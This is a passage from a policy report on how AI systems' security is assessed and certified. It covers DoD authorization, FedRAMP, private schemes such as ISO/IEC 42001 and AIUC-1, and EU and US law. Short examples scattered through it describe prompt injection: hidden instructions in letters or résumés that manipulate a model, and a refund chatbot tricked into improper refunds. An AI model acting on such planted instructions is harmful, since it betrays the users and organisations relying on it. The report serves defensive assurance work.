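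DoD identified threats through interviews with its own experts, other analysis and MITRE ATLAS, on which it relies heavily. An appendix links attacks to mitigations and lists priority controls for the design, development, deployment and monitoring phases. It has no such tables for decommissioning, although the main text has a section on it. The controls come from CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems that DoD applies to all its systems, so a defense team can't assume that SAFE-AI's column of civilian baselines matches its own obligations.

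Much of the guide's security advice resembles SAFE-AI's. For models and training data, DoD recommends integrity checks (SI-7), notification agreements with suppliers (SR-8), log review (AU-6) and monitoring (SI-4), all of which are among SAFE-AI's 100 controls. It also recommends code review (SA-11(1)), which is not among those controls.

DoD treats a model as a component, "technology below the system level", which goes through a shorter process called Assess Only. The team assesses the model, lists its software components and adds the evidence to the authorization package of the infrastructure that will host it. The official authorizes the whole system, and the model never receives its own authorization. Several systems can reuse the same evidence. This makes sense for facts about the model's files and origin, but evidence about its behavior is harder to reuse. If a military hospital connected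 the benefits agency's model to a different plugin, the earlier tests wouldn't show which files that plugin could expose.

The guide also emphasizes testing more than SAFE-AI's question sets do. Teams scan the infrastructure and any application on it, fix serious findings, and retest the model in case the fixes changed how it works. DoD also wants testing under realistic, contested conditions. If a team can't fix a high or critical finding before deployment, the official must either refuse authorization or justify granting it in the POA&M and note the residual risk. A team that tailors the controls still can't skip steps or accept risks that it can't manage.

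### The September 2025 construct

Two months after that guide, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to move it away from static checklists and manual work under the RMF. Carroll lists the construct's ten principles. Some concern how teams build and oversee software, such as automation, continuous monitoring and *DevSecOps*, the practice of building security checks into frequent, automated software releases. Others can save effort by letting a system inherit controls from shared services or letting one organization reuse another's assessment, which is called *reciprocity*. The list also includes training and a focus on critical controls.

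The emphasis on critical controls could change an AI assessment the most. An official who now expects several hundred controls before launch might instead require a short list and leave the rest for later. Whether that is safer depends on which controls are on the list. For the benefits assistant, it would have to include AC-6 (least privilege) on the plugin, but a list written for ordinary cloud software might apply least privilege only to employee accounts.

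Carroll thinks the construct suits cloud-hosted applications that fit within the department's shared services. She doubts it will help as much with commercial software that wasn't designed to government standards, or with AI that runs on equipment in the field, such as drones. In August 2026, she judged the construct too new for anyone to assess its effects.

### FedRAMP and hosted models

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses an unclassified cloud service once and puts the results in a shared repository for other agencies. A hosted language model is a cloud service, so the benefits agency could look in the repository for evidence on the parts of its hybrid controls that the provider handles. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in the defense authorization act for 2023, with a presumption that one agency's authorization of a cloud provider is adequate for others.

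The agency would still have to authorize its assistant. An authorization covers the people, procedures and technology in one system with one purpose. Carroll says program managers and contractors often mistake a provider's authorization for permission to use the service however they like. FedRAMP's assessors can examine the provider's encryption, but they can't test a plugin that the agency wrote afterward.

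DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorization through reciprocity for public information. For controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, the provider must meet extra controls known as FedRAMP+.

FedRAMP is trying to automate its work through an initiative called FedRAMP 20x, with machine-readable documents, automated checks of evidence and AI-assisted assessment. Software can easily check whether encryption is on, but a prompt injection test is harder to automate because someone first has to choose the test inputs and decide how many failures to tolerate. FedRAMP also depends on people, and it calls hiring and keeping enough staff its greatest risk. Agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they were unwilling to sponsor some services because of the cost.

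### CSET's criticism

Carroll, a Space Force major and former CSET fellow, calls the authorization process slow, duplicative and ineffective. She says newcomers face the worst delays before anyone assesses a control. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials with different forms and expectations, and no central directory lists them. Vendors and program managers therefore look for any official who will take them on, and they have reason to prefer one who asks for less.

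She also argues that the process rewards the wrong things. An official may have hundreds of systems to consider and can get into trouble for a breach, but traditionally not for a delay. Many officials lack the expertise to judge every system in the queue, so a package that looks familiar is easier to get approved, however secure the system is. Some assessors already ask for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service, and she expects AI to widen the gap in expertise. A team might pass with SAFE-AI's weak answers because its assessor had never seen a language model.

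Her evidence is better on the kinds of delay than on their length. She looked for baseline figures in public and internal government repositories and found none for the whole process or for any single stage. The most specific numbers come from one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the process took up to 36 months. More than half of those projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. Most of the remaining evidence comes from government audits and practitioners' accounts. She illustrates each step with a hypothetical drone program, and she acknowledges that her chart of where the time goes is also illustrative. The brief's most serious claim is that civilians may have died because software fixes were waiting for approval. Its source is a former intelligence officer who said on a podcast that he believed this.

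Carroll proposes publishing the critical controls and each official's area of authority, and putting compliance documents in a machine-readable format. These changes would barely weaken security, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that an agency requires least privilege. She also makes a more ambitious proposal: once a system meets the critical controls, stop treating the rest as a checklist and have AI agents attack the system continuously instead. For the benefits assistant, such agents could send thousands of manipulated letters to each new version of the model, far more than any assessor could write. But they would be unlikely to discover that the provider keeps documents for 30 days, which the human assessors learned by reading its settings. Carroll warns that the agents may be inaccurate and that people may trust them too readily.

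### Why keep the process at all?

In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the department, proposed the more radical change of dropping pre-authorization compliance requirements and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military and intelligence systems because a financial penalty can't undo the exposure of sensitive data or the loss of a life. The same reasoning applies to the claimants, whose diagnoses would remain exposed however much the provider paid.

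An authorization also gives security staff leverage when program managers have deadlines, users want software that works, and vendors resist expensive redesigns. The Defense Department keeps authority over cybersecurity separate from authority over purchasing so that cost and schedule don't override security. The benefits agency might have fixed its hidden-text problem without an outside assessment, but it would have had much less reason to look for the problem once the assistant was in use.

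The strongest objection is that an approval is based on the system as it was on one day. Software changes with every update, and a provider can change a hosted model without any action by the agency. Continuous monitoring should address this, but Carroll finds that agencies rarely achieve it, although it has been a formal requirement since 2014. Delays in approval can also leave users without a needed security fix.

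One response is to authorize the way a team makes changes. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained this *continuous authorization* in 2018, which let it release updates that passed its checks without a new approval each time. The department's 2024 criteria for continuous authorization require continuous monitoring, active cyber defense and DevSecOps. The rule about rerunning 200 tests on each new model applies the same idea on a smaller scale. It doesn't make a first authorization faster, because an official still has to decide whether the tests are good enough.

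Congress has tried to make officials answer for delays through the 2026 defense authorization act, which requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal stalled approvals, and written reasons for delays. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on its authorization decisions and denials, which may start to fill the gap in the data. These rules don't bind the intelligence agencies, which must separately approve any military system that handles their most sensitive information.

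## What do private AI security certificates check?

A company that buys an AI product has no authorizing official to study the evidence, and the supplier is unlikely to let it send in assessors, so it can ask for a certificate instead. Four private schemes offer one for AI: ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI, HITRUST's AI security certification and AIUC-1. The schemes don't all check the same things, so a buyer who treats them as interchangeable may rely on a check that was never made. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI, STAR and HITRUST assessors mainly examine controls, and AIUC-1 includes attacks on the running product.

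### From application to certificate

Suppose a software company sells a chatbot that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company applies to a certification body. That body must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published that July and which adds rules for AI. National accreditation boards check the certification bodies. India's board, NABCB (2026), requires compliance with both standards, and its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants for accreditation, reproduces much of the standards' text.

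The supplier first proposes a *scope*, which is the products, sites and activities the certificate will cover. It also writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it applies. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. The supplier can therefore leave out its other products, but it can't leave out the refund function on the grounds that it is the riskiest part.

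The certification body then chooses a team of auditors who, as a group, understand AI, the supplier's line of business and all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001's annex. In the first stage of the audit, they study the design of the supplier's management system on paper. In the second, they check whether the supplier follows its own policies by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading a sample of documents and records. The rules allow other methods but don't require anyone to attack the chatbot.

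The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate. If the auditors report a major failure, the supplier must correct it, and the certification body must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. For a minor failure, the supplier needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a newly certified supplier can still have known problems.

A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a smaller *surveillance audit* and do a full audit in the third year. The certification body can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the supplier refuses the scheduled audits or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

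Nearly everything the auditors find is confidential, so a buyer who wants to know what they found has to ask the supplier for the report. The supplier may also tell the certification body in advance that it won't show its source code or raw data. The certification body then has to decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how the company manages AI

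ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. The "management system" in its title means the policies, roles and routines through which a company runs its AI work. The standard has clauses on leadership, planning, operation and improvement, and an annex with 38 controls. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a company must assess its risks and also the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society.

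A certificate shows that a company has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must carry a statement that it does not authorize product labelling. A supplier can say on its website that its management system is certified, but it can't put the certification mark on its chatbot, which would imply that the chatbot itself had been approved.

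For example, the supplier might list prompt injection as a risk, make an engineer responsible for it and schedule a test every quarter. The auditors can confirm that the tests took place and that managers read the results. Even if the chatbot issued improper refunds in 30 percent of the test attacks, the supplier could still meet the standard if the managers accepted that risk under the company's own rules.

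The supplier must tell the certification body, without delay, about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new model. If the supplier replaced the chatbot's model the day after the audit and followed its own change procedure, it probably wouldn't have to report this until the next surveillance audit.

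A certificate may cover only some of a company's services. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using Amazon's image-recognition service could not have relied on it. Bedrock also gives customers access to models from several developers, and an audit of how AWS manages the service does not test each model. The certificate predates ISO/IEC 42006, which set extra rules for AI certifiers.

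ISO keeps no consolidated count of certificates. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organizations by mid-2026, but that number could easily be very inaccurate.

### STAR for AI: from questionnaire to audit

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and publishes the results in a public, searchable registry. Version 1.1 of the matrix has 247 control objectives and 320 questions, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co.

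At Level 1, the supplier answers the questionnaire itself, with no outside audit. The supplier can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted, for which the Cloud Security Alliance uses AI to evaluate the answers. This evaluation may catch vague or incomplete answers, but it can't verify whether a well-written answer is true, because the software reads only what the supplier wrote.

Level 2 has changed considerably since it began on 20 November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the first version, which required a supplier to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. Independent auditors had examined the supplier's management system, but the only evidence on the matrix's controls was the supplier's own answers and an automated score.

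The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026) sets rules for auditors assessing those controls during an ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit. The Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds a scale for scoring how well an organization manages them. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, there is now also a route through SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's general controls.

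The earliest certificates therefore rest on weaker evidence than the name suggests. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026), a summary on a business news site, reports that Andesite became the third company in the world to do so on 28 January 2026. All three reached Level 2 before the March rules. A buyer should check when a supplier reached Level 2 and by which route.

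On the ISO routes, STAR certification extends the scope of an existing certificate, so its surveillance audits should follow the same yearly cycle. The auditors assess controls rather than test the product by attacking it. Changing the model has much the same consequences as under ISO/IEC 42001.

### HITRUST: scored controls on a deployed system

HITRUST, a US company that became known for certifying information security in healthcare, comes closer to certifying an individual product. Its AI certification is for deployed systems, and HITRUST's *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance* lists generative models, predictive models and older rule-based systems among those covered. Assessors consider the model, the AI platform, any specialized computing equipment and the ordinary IT around them. HITRUST explicitly excludes other concerns such as AI privacy, ethics and transparency.

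To get this certificate, a supplier has to add the AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, which range from the basic e1 through the i1 to the most thorough, the r2. HITRUST (2024) calls the AI part ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2. Version 11.4.0 of HITRUST's framework has up to 44 AI requirements, according to its *Up to 44 added requirements*, though later versions may differ. The e1 has another 44 requirements of its own, so a supplier on the easiest route faces at most 88.

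I think HITRUST is right to require a general security assessment alongside the AI one. A chatbot with excellent defenses against prompt injection is still unsafe if its administrators share a password. HITRUST removed general IT threats from its list of AI threats because the general assessment already covers them.

An external assessor carries out the assessment and HITRUST reviews it. According to HITRUST (2024), to pass an ai2 the supplier needs an average score of at least 62 in every domain of the underlying r2, with the AI requirements included. An average can hide a low score on a single requirement. In a hypothetical domain with four requirements, scores of 80, 80, 80 and 20 would average 65 and meet the threshold, even if the 20 was for the control that matters most to the buyer.

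HITRUST's topics include security evaluations "such as AI red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The supplier apparently arranges these evaluations, and the assessor checks whether it does so properly. A buyer should ask for the evaluation results as well as the HITRUST score.

An e1 or i1 certificate lasts one year, and an r2 certificate lasts two years with an interim assessment. A new model could therefore be in service for months before an assessor looks at it, unless the supplier arranges an earlier review.

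### AIUC-1: attacks on the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 scheme in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critique by a cybersecurity executive, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The certificate covers a specific AI system or product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching. Because the STAR registry also includes AIUC-1 certificates, a buyer who finds a supplier there has to check which scheme it passed.

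AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first such firm. BSI offers an audit of the supplier's policies, processes and operational controls under its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, claims that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can pass. Sensiba sells these audits, so a buyer has reason to ask to see the report.

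If that description is accurate, AIUC-1 gives much more direct evidence about the refund chatbot than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. As with the benefits agency's 20 letters, the result depends on which attacks the testers choose, so the buyer needs to know which attacks AIUC tried, how many succeeded and how many successes it tolerated.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual. If the supplier changes the model, the next test is at most about three months away, much sooner than under the other schemes. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

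He also points out that AIUC doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Documents alone can be enough to meet some controls on safety and society. General IT security is mostly outside the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance compared AIUC-1 with its own matrix and found 104 controls with a "full gap". AIUC leaves 97 of these to ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore poor evidence that a supplier protects its servers and staff accounts.

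| Scheme | What the assessors examine | Attacks on the running system | Normal repetition | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system, including 38 reference controls | Not required of the auditors | Yearly surveillance, full audit every three years | Auditors review changes at the next visit |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Controls from the matrix, in addition to an ISO audit or SOC 2 report | Not a separate step | Yearly surveillance on the ISO routes | As for ISO/IEC 42001 on the ISO routes |
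| HITRUST ai1 and ai2 | Up to 44 AI requirements and a general security assessment | Among the topics; apparently arranged by the supplier | One year, or two with an interim assessment | The buyer should ask whether an assessor has examined the new model |
| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls and the behavior of one product | Yes, by AIUC | Quarterly tests, yearly audit | AIUC tests again within about three months |

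### What a buyer can infer

An online furniture retailer wants to buy the refund chatbot. The supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that an accredited certification body issued 14 months ago. The certificate's scope is "AI products for customer service".

| Subject | The retailer may infer | It may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The supplier has a process for finding and treating AI risks, and outsiders have audited it | The supplier found every serious risk or treated each one well |
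| The chatbot | It is probably within the certificate's scope | The auditors tested it |
| Prompt injection | The supplier should have considered it | The chatbot resists it, or fails less often than a competitor's |
| Earlier problems | The supplier had fixed any major failures that the auditors reported before it got the certificate | There were no minor failures, or the supplier has since fixed them |
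| The current model | The supplier should have a procedure for changing models | Anyone outside the company has examined this one |
| The law | The auditors considered whether the supplier's system helps it meet legal requirements | The supplier complies with the law |
| The retailer's own setup | Nothing | The refund limit and permissions that the retailer chooses are safe |

The retailer should first confirm that the certificate is still valid, because the supplier's first surveillance audit was due within 12 months. It should then ask the supplier for the statement of applicability, the latest audit report, the model's current version and the results of any test attacks on the refund function. The certificate can't replace test results if the supplier refuses to provide any.

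Other certificates would support different conclusions. A STAR Level 1 listing would give the retailer only the supplier's answers to a standard set of questions. If a HITRUST certificate covered this chatbot, the retailer could infer that an outside assessor had scored the AI security controls on the deployed system. An AIUC-1 certificate would show that someone had recently tested the product by attacking it, but the test would be of limited use if the tested version could refund up to $50 and the retailer raised the limit to $500.

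### The case for certificates

Without a common scheme, a supplier with 300 business customers may have to answer 300 slightly different security questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance claims that its STAR program reduces this work. This is plausible, since a supplier can publish one set of answers and refer customers to it, though cautious customers may still send their own questions. Small customers probably gain the most, because they may have no one who knows what to ask about a language model.

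Common requirements also make suppliers easier to compare. If two companies answer the same 320 questions, a buyer can notice, for example, that one of them doesn't say who can change its model.

An audit can improve the supplier's security as well as describe it. An ISO auditor who reports a major failure can withhold the certificate until the supplier fixes it. The supplier may have large contracts that depend on the certificate, which gives the auditor leverage even if they never examine the chatbot.

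AIUC's certification also makes a supplier eligible for the company's insurance. Its founders argue that this gives the company a reason to test strictly, because it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This should help where AIUC carries much of the risk itself. The incentive is weaker if a policy excludes the most expensive failures, or if a supplier gets the certificate but doesn't buy the insurance.

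### The client pays the assessor

In all four schemes, the company that wants the certificate pays for the assessment. An auditor known for strictness may lose clients to one who promises a quick and easy process. Zeltser sees this pressure in SOC 2 and expects it to affect AIUC-1 too. He compares AIUC-1 with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

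ISO's rules reduce certification bodies' conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the client still chooses the certification body and pays its fees. Certification bodies can't advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't do their internal audits. An employee who has advised a client as a consultant should normally stay off that client's audit for two years. The certification body also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' revenue.

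AIUC has a more serious conflict of interest because it writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the product, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. No outside accreditation body supervises it. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also helps clients close gaps before testing them. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an ISO certifier could not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems, because it would then have to judge its own advice.

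*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits of leading AI developers, recommends that audit firms avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their revenue, keep consulting separate from auditing and disclose financial ties. It suggests that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays the auditor directly. AIUC and the ISO certification bodies could publish their audit terms without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

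### Little evidence on results

None of the four schemes seems to have published figures on whether certified products suffer fewer successful attacks. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* advertises "Proven AI Security Against Today's Threats" but gives no outcome data for its AI certificates. AWS reports that its first ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, but that audit concerned how AWS manages AI rather than how often anyone has manipulated its services.

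There is also no well-documented case of a certified AI system failing in a way that the audit should have prevented. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applies a method based on ISO/IEC 42001 to an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. ISO published the standard two months after the accident, so the case can't show whether a certificate would have helped.

Academic research on AI audits doesn't fill the gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review, found that fewer than 5 percent of the documents it examined referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half didn't specify who the auditor was. More than 66 percent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the findings reflect the state of the research more than the quality of commercial audits.

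AIUC is best placed to produce the missing evidence because it attacks the same products every quarter. It could publish, without naming suppliers, how many attacks succeed at a supplier's first test and how many still succeed a year later.

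## Which laws and contracts require AI security to be shown?

SAFE-AI, ETSI's standard and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. They become binding when a legislature puts similar requirements into a statute, or when a customer, usually a government, writes them into a contract.

What the company then owes varies a good deal. Take a supplier that sells a model for screening résumés. Under a *duty to be secure*, it breaks the rules if applicants can manipulate the model too easily, however good its paperwork. Under a *duty to document*, it has to write down how it handles security, so an honest description of weak defenses might be enough. Under a *duty to be audited*, an outsider has to check its work. Most laws mix these duties, but each has a main one:

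| Instrument | Main duty | Who owes it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Be secure | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Be secure | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Be secure | Manufacturers of hardware and software | Mostly 11 December 2027 |
| US defense authorization act for 2026, section 1513 | Be secure | Defense contractors, once the department changes its contract rules | No date |
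| US General Services Administration clause | Be secure | Suppliers of language models to the government | 19 October 2026 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Document | Developers of the most powerful models | 1 January 2026; 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Be audited | Such developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Be audited | Six companies that signed it | Signed 29 September 2026; not enforceable |

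### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, while Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, which may contain AI. The duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so the résumé screener has until 2 December 2027.

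High-risk systems must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's page *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches among the attacks that suppliers should take measures against. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a résumé with a hidden instruction to rank its author first would probably still be covered, because the article includes inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

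The law doesn't define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity numerically. It requires the Commission to encourage methods of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which might or might not include resistance to attack. Under Article 13, the supplier must describe in its instructions the level of cybersecurity it tested for. Without a common measure, one supplier could report that 3 percent of manipulated résumés succeeded and another only that it had tested for manipulation.

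*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to relate the law's terms to those used in machine-learning research. The mismatch in terms is a practical problem because researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a matter of robustness, whereas Article 15 lists them under cybersecurity. An engineer and a lawyer could therefore each assume that the other's tests cover them.

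### The unfinished standard

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A supplier can use another method, but must then persuade the authorities that the method is good enough.

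Being a European Standard is not enough for ETSI's EN 304 223 to give a supplier this presumption, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give it either. The standard intended for Article 15 is prEN 18282, a draft. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, work began in October 2024 and the draft covers only AI-specific security. A supplier that followed it fully would still need to secure its passwords and servers by other means.

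According to StandICT.eu's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, the draft will provide objective criteria for judging whether a technical solution is adequate. This would improve on ETSI's requirement to "withstand" attacks, but objective criteria can still be easy to meet, as OWASP's rule on changing credentials is.

National standards bodies could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, as CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows. A formal vote would normally follow, but because their AI standards were late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip that vote when the consultation is positive. Comments then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they take this route with prEN 18282, a flaw reported in July could remain in the first edition, and suppliers who follow that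 edition could still get the presumption. CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have announced the result of the consultation.

### Who checks a high-risk system?

For most uses in Annex III, the supplier checks its own system. Under Article 43, the supplier of the résumé screener examines its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No one outside the supplier has to test the model by attacking it first, though authorities can investigate later. An employer therefore can't take the mark as evidence of independent security testing.

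A different rule applies to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. If the supplier has fully applied harmonised standards, it can either assess the system itself or hire a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has approved to assess products. If no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the number of outside checks on biometric systems. This is defensible if the standards are good, because a clear test applied by the supplier may be better than an outsider's judgment of what "appropriate" means.

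AI in products covered by Annex I generally goes through the assessment that already applies to the product. For many medical devices, that assessment involves a notified body, which must now also consider Article 15.

### Powerful models and ordinary software

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most capable models. The act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement mainly concerns theft and tampering, the dangers that RAND's security levels address. The same article also requires adversarial testing of the model. The cybersecurity duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect it.

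A developer can have this duty while one of its customers has the duty in Article 15. If the résumé screener runs on such a model, the developer has to protect the model's weights, and the screener's supplier still has to deal with manipulated résumés.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements for hardware and software products in general, such as secure default settings and security updates. Some high-risk AI systems fall under both this law and the AI Act. A manufacturer that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires. It still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. The overlap is limited because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and generally doesn't cover software that customers only use through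 a website, which is how many employers would use a résumé screener.

### The Pentagon's missing framework

In the US, the closest thing to a general duty of AI security is in defense procurement. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, among other things. It must also apply to model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a system.

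Section 1513 combines two ways of setting a level of protection that NIST and RAND use separately. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and the framework must give priority to the highly capable systems that attackers want most. For those systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

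Section 1513 instructs the department to write the framework and then amend its procurement regulations or take similar action. The requirements do not bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department until it has taken both steps. The framework must, as far as possible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defense contractors show that they protect sensitive information.

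The law firm analysis *CMMC for AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that the provision sets no deadline for the framework. The department only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* notes, and the department doesn't appear to have published a framework. CMMC's final rules came in autumn 2025, following a 2020 defense act, so contractors may have a long wait for the AI framework.

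They also can't be sure which kind of check the framework will extend. CMMC was supposed to require many more third-party audits from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. Small suppliers had complained about costs and long waits for assessors, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any repairs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, which covers the hearing, adds that a September memo told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements.

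Contractors' security obligations have not changed. The Department of War continues to enforce SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems, and self-assessments remain in place. If section 1513 now extends CMMC in its current form, a company could have to meet demanding rules for its model weights while only the company itself checks whether it complies.

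Section 1512 of the same act requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1533 requires the department to assess its major AI systems using a standard framework. Both sections cover the department's own work, not what contractors must prove.

The department has been quicker to make its existing guidance binding for software development. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 allows its components to use AI services for proprietary software development only if the services follow the AI tailoring guide's cybersecurity requirements and have formal approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also lists contract terms for approved services. The provider must guarantee that it won't use government data to train public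 models, and must let designated authorities audit use of the service. Vendors of coding assistants therefore have a reason to follow the guide without waiting for section 1513.

### Language models in federal contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has a contract clause for language models. It applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and will receive or produce government data. A supplier that only uses a chatbot to draft its own emails is normally exempt. GSA's June 2026 proposal would have covered many more incidental uses, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), but GSA narrowed it after industry complaints.

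The final clause requires data protection, incident reporting and notice of changes to the model. The benefits agency in the earlier example had to negotiate for that notice itself, but a GSA contract with this clause would already include it.

A contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model. Suppose an integrator sells the government an assistant built on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the integrator may depend on the model's provider for the information it must pass on, and recommends putting matching duties into its agreement with the provider. A small integrator may have trouble getting a large AI company to accept those duties.

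The clause also requires the contractor to check that its subcontractors can handle government data. The contractor may rely on the subcontractors' own attestations or on existing FedRAMP, audit or certification material. This allows private assurance to be used in public contracts and avoids repeated assessments, but a certificate is no stronger as evidence here than in a private purchase.

### Illinois and its auditors

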